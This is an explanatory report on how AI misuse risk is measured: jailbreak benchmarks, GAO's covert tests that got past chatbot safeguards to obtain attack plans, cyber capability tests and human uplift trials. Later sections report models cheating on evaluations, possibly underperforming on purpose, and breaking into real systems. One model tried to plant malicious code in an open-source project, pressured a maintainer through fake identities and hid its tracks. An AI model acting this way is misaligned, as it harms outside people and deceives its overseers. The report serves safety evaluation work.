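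MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gave results for 39 text models tested with the draft version, 0.5. Under attack, 35 of them got lower safety grades, and the average safety score fell by 19.81 points. The gap was smaller in version 1.0, but that version used a different and much smaller group of systems, and changed how it chose requests and attacks and how it graded replies. Any of these changes could account for the smaller gap, so it does not show that models have improved since the draft.

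The grades also need careful interpretation, because all but the top one are relative to a reference system. In the MLCommons general safety benchmark, a "Good" system gives between half and one and a half times as many violating replies as the reference system, and a "Poor" one gives more than three times as many. If the reference system fails on 2 percent of requests, a system that fails on 2.5 percent is "Good", but whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm in question. The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1 percent violating replies. The official test set has 12,000 prompts in each language, which is enough to measure a rate that low, whereas a set of 264 is too small.

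For an assessor, the benchmark's largest limitation is its choice of systems. All eight are open-weight, and a skilled attacker who downloaded one would probably alter its weights, but the benchmark excludes such attacks. The results also do not transfer to a hosted product with classifiers and account bans, which Maple and colleagues expect to be more resilient than a model without these safeguards. The benchmark is most useful for comparing how well different models' refusal training holds up against ordinary users with jailbreaks copied from others.

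### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the U.S. Congress, tested hosted products directly in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security or cause economic harm. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, describes tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four most popular platforms according to usage statistics. The developers did not know about the tests at the time.

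GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and identified them by letter instead of name in the published results. All four platforms produced information that someone could use in an attack. Each suggested a method and specific targets, and three suggested when to strike. Getting this information took less than 12 hours on each platform, although GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

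In every test, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO's staff got around them with common techniques. GAO then agreed with experts which parts of the plans it could safely verify, and checked them through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts. One of the experts was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh of GAO said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The plans also had mistakes. Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions wrongly placed roads in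 one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

This is stronger evidence than an ordinary jailbreak test in one respect, because specialists judged whether the content was correct. It also shows that counting individual replies can be misleading. Walsh told FedScoop about a discussion with one of the companies, which had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. By the company's count, a third got benign answers, a third got refusals and a third got redirections towards something less harmful. On those figures the attack success rate would be close to zero, yet GAO got what it wanted. Perhaps a few replies outside the three groups provided the harmful content, or perhaps the benign answers became harmful when combined. Either way, this test should be scored on the finished plan.

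The companies conceded some points. In a letter that Mascaro quotes, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said that it could not verify GAO's findings. It also disputed the comparison between models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said that their products had improved since. That may well be true, but someone would have to repeat the tests to confirm it.

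GAO tested each platform only once, so its results can't be read as a success rate. Even if the four products are treated as one, four successes in four attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 47 percent, by the same reasoning as for the 30 refusals (0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47). The tests also can't rank the platforms, since two of them faced one scenario and two faced the other. No number of refusals could prove that a platform is reliable, but one success is enough to show that it isn't, so the tests do establish that none of the four could be relied on to stop a determined user at that time.

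The most important gap in GAO's tests is that nobody tried to write the same plans without AI, using a search engine and a library. GAO's summary says that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms assembled it within hours, "rather than weeks or months". If that is right, the platforms mainly saved time, which could matter a good deal to an impatient or poorly organised attacker. But "weeks or months" is GAO's judgement, since it did not measure how long the work takes without AI. GAO also stopped at the plan, so its results do not show how many people who have a plan could get the materials, avoid the police and carry it out. Hassan said that the AI threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical". The tests support that claim insofar as they show that the safeguards failed, but they do not show how many more attacks would succeed as a result.

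### Why run these tests at all

Prompt-level testing is necessary, although critics can fairly say that it measures compliance, covers only known attacks and omits the baseline. It showed that common techniques could bypass the safeguards of four widely used products within a day, which an evaluation with the safeguards off could not have shown.

The tests are also easy to repeat. Once a team has its requests, attacks and grader, running them again takes little more than computing time and some human checking, while a laboratory study with recruited participants can take months. Repeating the tests matters because hosted products change often, sometimes without any change to the underlying model. For example, a classifier adjusted to block fewer harmless questions from biology students may also let through harmful requests that it used to block.

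Running the same tests before and after each change can catch such regressions. MLCommons promotes its benchmark for this purpose, with an organisation setting a target, adding a safeguard, testing again and acting on the result. Cisco recommends holding back a deployment if results get worse for the most important attack types and kinds of content. It also wants developers to publish success rates for each family of attack with every release, which would let outsiders see a decline that would be hidden in an overall average.

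Detecting a small regression takes a larger test than many teams run. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2 percent to 4 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a team needs about 1,100 independent attempts on each version. Sending both versions the same requests usually reduces that number. With only 100 attempts on each, a team would expect 2 successes before the change and 4 after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

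## Measuring what the model can do

A jailbroken product might give criminals attacking a hospital a convincing plan for reaching the backup servers, but a jailbreak test does not show whether the model could carry out the plan. Evaluators test this by giving the model the task and checking the result. Their tests range from short questions to simulated company networks that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Realistic tests cost more, so evaluators usually run fewer of them and get a less precise result.

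### From question sets to cyber ranges

Question sets are the cheapest tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private ones, in chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts with PhDs or similar experience score 48 percent on the chemistry set and 38 percent on the biology set. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models had by then beaten the experts by up to 60 percent in relative terms, which in biology would be a score of about 61 percent.

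A high score on a question set shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that it can apply it to a real problem. Question sets also stop being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores for six leading models. They score between 92.6 and 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and between 19.1 and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where they have to complete tasks on a computer's command line.

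In some tests, the model produces a longer piece of writing. AISI has models write laboratory protocols and scores them from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. It then tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid. A good protocol shows that the model can turn knowledge into a plan, though someone still has to do the lab work.

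In a narrow skill task, the model has to do something a computer can check. The usual form in cybersecurity is capture the flag, where the model breaks into a small, self-contained system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI estimates how long each task would take an expert, then uses the model's results to calculate a time horizon, the task length at which the model has a given chance of success. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

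The 80 percent threshold is a choice, and a lower one gives a longer horizon. METR, a nonprofit that runs similar tests on software tasks, reports horizons at 50 percent. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a 2025 article from a company that tests models' offensive security skills, uses 10 percent as an example. For misuse, a low threshold makes sense if the attacker can retry easily and unnoticed. An attacker who gets only one attempt before being detected needs a more reliable model, so a higher threshold fits that case.

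Narrow tasks test only some of the skills that a real attack requires, and AISI is running out of hard ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that only six tasks in its suite take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a token limit.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a harder public test of how well a model can build exploits. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute), describes the scoring. The model can earn up to 16 marks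 of progress per vulnerability, from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw, because the patch it provides shows where the flaw is. The research organisation Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that most of them also measured how well models build exploits, although an attacker has to find a weakness first.

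Long agentic tasks test whether a model can keep working towards a goal over many steps, using tools and recovering from its mistakes. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed more than 40 percent. In PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. Tasks like these have a clear goal and quick feedback, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability in work where mistakes can take weeks to show up, such as laboratory biology.

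A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence. A second range, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. Ranges show whether a model can combine its skills and keep track of a long operation, and the number of completed steps shows how far it got. However, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on only these two ranges, which are a small sample of the world's networks.

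Ranges may not stay difficult for long either. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation and recommends environments with active defenders, which are much more expensive.

The most realistic option is to test the model on real systems. In one early result from Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a model chained several vulnerabilities to get private information from a mobile device. A verified success of this kind is hard to dispute because there was no published solution to copy. When a model fails, the evaluators may not be able to tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find.

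### How CAISI turns many scores into one

To judge how close a model is to the frontier, an assessor has to combine results from different tests. Models rarely take the same tests, and 60 percent on a hard test may be more impressive than 90 percent on an easy one, so a plain average doesn't work. CAISI instead uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answered different exam questions.

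The theory gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

Raising θ by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, therefore multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI calls this increase 400 points, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. If A is the model's ability in points and D is the task's difficulty, then:

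odds of success = 10^((A − D) / 400)

A model that solves half the tasks at some difficulty has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 on the same tasks, so it solves 10 out of every 11, or about 91 percent. Another 400 points would raise the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99 percent.

| Success rate of the first model | Success rate of a model 100 points higher | Success rate of a model 400 points higher |
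|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 16.5% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 90.9% |
| 90% | 94.1% | 98.9% |

The same 400 points raise a 10 percent success rate by 43 percentage points but a 90 percent rate by only 9. A test that the best models nearly always pass therefore can't separate them, even if their abilities differ a lot.

CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a table of results, which for its overall score covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks. This links models that took different tests. Suppose model A solves 50 percent of an easy set and 9.1 percent of a hard set. Its odds are 1 to 1 on the easy set and 1 to 10 on the hard one, so the hard set is 400 points harder. Model B takes only the hard set and solves half of it. B is therefore 400 points above A, and the formula predicts that B would solve about 91 percent of the easy set.

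That prediction fails if B is a specialist. The formula assumes that a single ability explains all the results and that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts scores well, but real models' abilities are more uneven than it assumes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite. An assessor interested in one skill should look at the tests of that skill before the aggregate score.

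### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a similar index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds one number for each benchmark, a slope α that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of different ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on it. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same improvement takes about 35 points. The effect of an index point on the odds therefore depends on the benchmark, whereas 400 CAISI points always multiply the odds by ten.

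Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI calculated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, a 5-point lead represents roughly four months of progress.

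For risk assessment, the general index is mostly useful for spotting models that deserve closer testing. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. For example, a model trained on genomes could be dangerous even if it couldn't pass a law exam. Epoch AI also publishes a separate index for cyber skills.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

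Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models at cyberattacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

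Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average. So a model may score about a third of the marks without producing any exploit that gives an attacker full control. Zero successes on 41 vulnerabilities are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7 percent on similar ones, by the method used earlier for refusals.

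On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the range in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. One success in ten gives a very rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 45 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, though, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of completing the range at least once. For that attacker, the one full completion matters more than the average of 17 steps.

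UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They caution that the test range, "The Last Ones", has no active defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise a model for triggering alerts, and contains a deliberate attack path. A hospital with competent security staff would be harder to attack, but results from the range can't show how much harder.

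The aggregate cyber score is weaker evidence. The way the evaluators had to host Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests, and its aggregate score comes from ExploitBench alone. They therefore give it a wider margin of error than other models' scores, but even that can't fully account for Kimi K3 being unusually good or bad at browser exploits compared with other cyber skills. Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks for its general index and at least two in a field for a specialised one, so it would not publish a score based on a single benchmark.

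A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that Kimi K3 did well on narrow tasks. The model was also the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It had no verified successes on the real systems in FrontierCyber. Irregular thinks the remaining gap to the best closed models comes less from a lack of knowledge than from difficulty staying reliable over a long operation. The two evaluations used different tests and reached similar conclusions, which makes the ranking more credible than either aggregate score could alone.

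### Elicitation and other sources of error

Most capability scores are probably too low, because evaluators didn't bring out everything the model could do. The clearest evidence comes from token limits. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million tokens.

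As a rough guide from AISI's data, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for risk.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular from March 2026, found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the study's example, a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points for each of roughly four and a half doublings. If the last doubling in an evaluation still added 5 points, the evaluators stopped too early and should report the score as a lower bound.

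Cost doesn't justify a low token limit when the attacker could afford a higher one. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The criminals in the hospital example have $5,000 to spend on AI, enough for hundreds of average runs. Evaluators spend more because they have to repeat many tasks for many models.

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI finds the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. It still uses the 2.5 million token limit to track progress over time, because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. That is sensible for a trend line, but the higher figure is the one to use when making a decision about a particular model.

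The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, also affects the score. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40 percent over a basic one, according to AISI, though the gap has since narrowed. CAISI used a standard scaffold for its agentic tests, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what each model could do with its own best tools. Small details also matter, as CAISI found when GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests without the answer format its developer recommended.

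Refusals lower the score too. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 42 of the other 70. It scores 42 percent, but it might be able to solve as many as 72 percent of the tasks. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of closed models for its capability tests but left their refusal training in place, so some refusals may have remained. Filling in refused answers with another model's can also distort the score. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a version of HealthBench, it used another Claude model's answers wherever Fable 5.1's provider refused, so the score partly reflects the other model's ability.

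Contamination, where a model has seen the test or its solutions during training, makes scores too high. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent. Because the models might have learned about the benchmark's older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, and Sol scored 5.5 percent.

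Contamination may not explain the whole drop. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of arbitrary code execution, whereas the original benchmark gives credit for partial progress. Still, Sol's score was nearly four-fifths of Astra's on the old test and about a seventh of Astra's on the new one. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, public scores would make these models look closer to the frontier than they are.

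Cheating also raises scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models about their cheating doesn't solve the problem, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews its test records by hand before publishing a capability result.

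Cheating made the time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol nearly useless. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on the general trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, and judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

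A model may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. METR saw Sol reason about its test environment. However, a model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on it. AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence that they did so unprompted. That finding needs regular updating because newer models are better at recognising tests. One useful check for deliberate underperformance is to train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than that training could plausibly explain.

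### Why a high score is stronger evidence than a low one

If a model breaks into a test system by legitimate means, evaluators know it can do so, even if they were lucky to see it. They don't have to show that they tried every prompt and tool. If the model fails, they may just not have found the prompts or tools it needed to succeed.

Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. An assessor thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't do a task. If it can, the test has a 60 percent chance of bringing this out. If it can't, it still has a 2 percent chance of passing, through contamination or cheating that nobody notices. By Bayes' rule:

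- after a pass, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.02), or about 97 percent
- after a failure, it is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.98), or about 29 percent

A model that passes the test almost certainly has the ability, but one that fails still has a nearly one in three chance of having it.

This depends on false passes being rare. If a model without the ability had a 40 percent chance of passing by cheating, a pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability only from 50 to 60 percent. METR had roughly this difficulty with Sol. But evaluators can usually investigate a suspicious pass by checking the record of what the model did for a leaked answer or a forbidden shortcut. A suspicious failure is harder to investigate, because they would have to look for a method that nobody tried.

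Better elicitation makes a failure more informative. If the test had a 95 percent chance of bringing out the ability, a failure would leave a probability of about 5 percent that the model has it. To get close to that, evaluators can raise the token limit until the score stops rising, remove refusals, fine-tune the model, and give a second team time to try its own tools. AISI is working out "minimum informative budgets" for this purpose. Even then, the result may not hold for later versions of the model. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete "Cooling Tower", but a later version under the same name did.

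### When a test reaches real systems

Good elicitation means giving a capable model a hard task, plenty of time, realistic tools and no filters. In 2026, these conditions led several models to act against real people and companies during tests. In July, OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four more incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems after a misconfiguration had connected their supposed simulation to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI also reported an incident in a testing environment belonging to Irregular, and Johnson reports in CyberScoop that Irregular knew of related incidents there with other developers' models.

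AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

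In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The 10 runs were therefore not independent and don't give a reliable rate for this behaviour.

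AISI attributes the incident partly to its own test design. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to avoid using the internet in this way, because it had not thought that necessary for models with alignment training. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

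The evidence is mixed on whether evaluators can rely on better-behaved models instead of containment. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, AISI reported on 28 September that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, like those Mythos 5 had attempted, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A good result in one scenario evidently doesn't carry over to another, so evaluators can't use it as a reason to relax containment.

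AISI has since begun requiring evaluators to justify internet access for each test instance instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. These measures make tests slower to prepare, and tighter network controls could make them less realistic. An evaluator who blocks the internet to keep a test safe should state this in the results, because a real attacker would have internet access and the measured score may therefore be too low.

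## Finding out how much the model helps a real attacker

Most capability tests run the model by itself, with tools and instructions that specialists have prepared. An attacker who uses the same model may ask it poor questions, miss its mistakes or be unable to carry out its advice. An uplift study tests the person and the model together, which jailbreak tests and capability tests don't do.

### How an uplift study works

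Evaluators usually run a randomised controlled trial, as researchers do to test medicines. They recruit people who resemble the actor in the scenario and assign them at random to two groups. Everyone gets the same task, the same time and ordinary tools such as a search engine, but only one group gets the model. Experts then score the results without knowing which group produced them.

Random assignment is needed because participants who chose to use the model might also be more motivated or better with computers, and the effect of those differences would be mistaken for the effect of the model. Blind scoring matters because a grader who expects the model to help may mark its users' work generously.

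*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a careful trial takes. The researchers had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend up to eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign participants to groups with and without a chatbot. Two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick a more striking one afterwards. They couldn't hide from participants which group they were in, so differences in morale may have affected the results.

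The comparison group also has to avoid AI, which is getting harder to arrange. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries with firewalls, and in the exit survey only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. With more AI use in the comparison group, a study would underestimate the uplift. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed without a model and 34 percent with one. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses the model, that group's success rate rises to 16 percent and the measured gain falls from 24 points to 18.

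*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other problems that can spoil a trial, including participants sharing what they learn and developers updating the model halfway through. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials to document similar problems and emerging remedies, such as standard task libraries.

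### Participants, task and safeguards

Trials usually recruit novices, who are easier to find than experts and have the most to learn. In the laboratory trial, 81 percent of participants were undergraduates and half came from biology-related fields, though none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They may have learned faster than typical novices. The trial lasted eight weeks and participants worked for hourly pay and a bonus, but a committed attacker might keep going for much longer. The result is weak evidence of how much a model would help trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

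The task has to resemble the harm without causing it, so evaluators use a proxy. A written plan is an easy proxy to use, but the model can improve the writing without improving the plan. A laboratory task is more realistic but still leaves a lot out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. Completing all of them would not show that someone could set up a laboratory and run the whole project.

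Evaluators must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial in which half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40 percent of those had to follow up at least three times. When participants meet refusals, a small effect could mean that the model has little relevant knowledge or that its refusals wasted their time.

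Adding a third group using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as in the hospital example, would distinguish between these explanations, but the study would need 50% more participants.

### The protocol study, and what 4.7 times the odds means

In AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

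An odds ratio is easy to misread, because 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the probability. If the probability of success without the model is p and the odds ratio is R, then:

probability with the model = Rp / (1 − p + Rp)

At a baseline of 10 percent, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.7 makes them 4.7 to 9, which is about 34 percent (4.7 ÷ 13.7). At a baseline of 50 percent, the odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying by 4.7 makes them 4.7 to 1, which is about 82 percent.

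| Success without the model | With the model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range for odds ratios of 2.8 to 7.9 | Gain at 4.7, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.7–7.4% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% | 24 |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% | 32 |
| 90% | 98% | 96–99% | 8 |

The same odds ratio can therefore describe a gain of 3.5 or 32 percentage points, depending on how often the internet group succeeded. An assessor needs the gain in points to estimate added successes, so researchers should publish both groups' success rates alongside the ratio.

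*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent when they used a model. The odds ratio was 4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, although accuracy itself increased by a factor of only about 3.5. Applying the odds ratio to a 5 percent baseline gives 18 percent, close to the measured figure. The study had 10 participants without a science or engineering background for its written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with a technical background for its coding and agentic tasks. In a group of ten, one unusually able person can noticeably shift the result, even if everyone answers many questions.

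Both studies point the same way. By 2025, models could substantially improve what novices produced on a screen.

### The laboratory trial

Participants in the laboratory trial who had AI access could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When the trial began in June 2025, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was added on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended.

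The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects ranging from the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6.

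The secondary results show more sign that the models helped. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in cell growing was significant, but this was one of several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

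Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. When they broke the tasks into smaller steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because the steps come in sequence and a person who gets an early start counts as ahead at several of them.

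A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial was too small to settle the matter, mainly because the work was harder than expected. Its planners had assumed completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Both sets of predictions were too high for both groups, which is a reason to be careful with risk estimates that rest on expert judgement alone.

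Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's completion rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12 percent. A trial would need about 400 people in each group, roughly five times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5 percent significance level. About 40 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 34 percent.

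*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new causal claims, which would raise the 400 to nearly 700. A strict level suits a scientist who wants to avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but it can be the wrong choice for a safety decision, where the worse mistake is to miss real help from the model. An assessor should look at the top of the interval and ask whether an effect that large would be tolerable. In this trial, the top is a completion rate of about 17 percent, against 6.6 percent without AI.

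### Why the two biology results differ

The models probably helped much more with writing the protocol than with completing the laboratory work. The laboratory trial's small size doesn't explain the difference between the two studies very well. If AI had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.7 in the trial, about 19 of the 77 people would have finished, instead of 4. The odds ratio calculated from the trial's counts is about 0.8, with a rough 95 percent interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which excludes 4.7.

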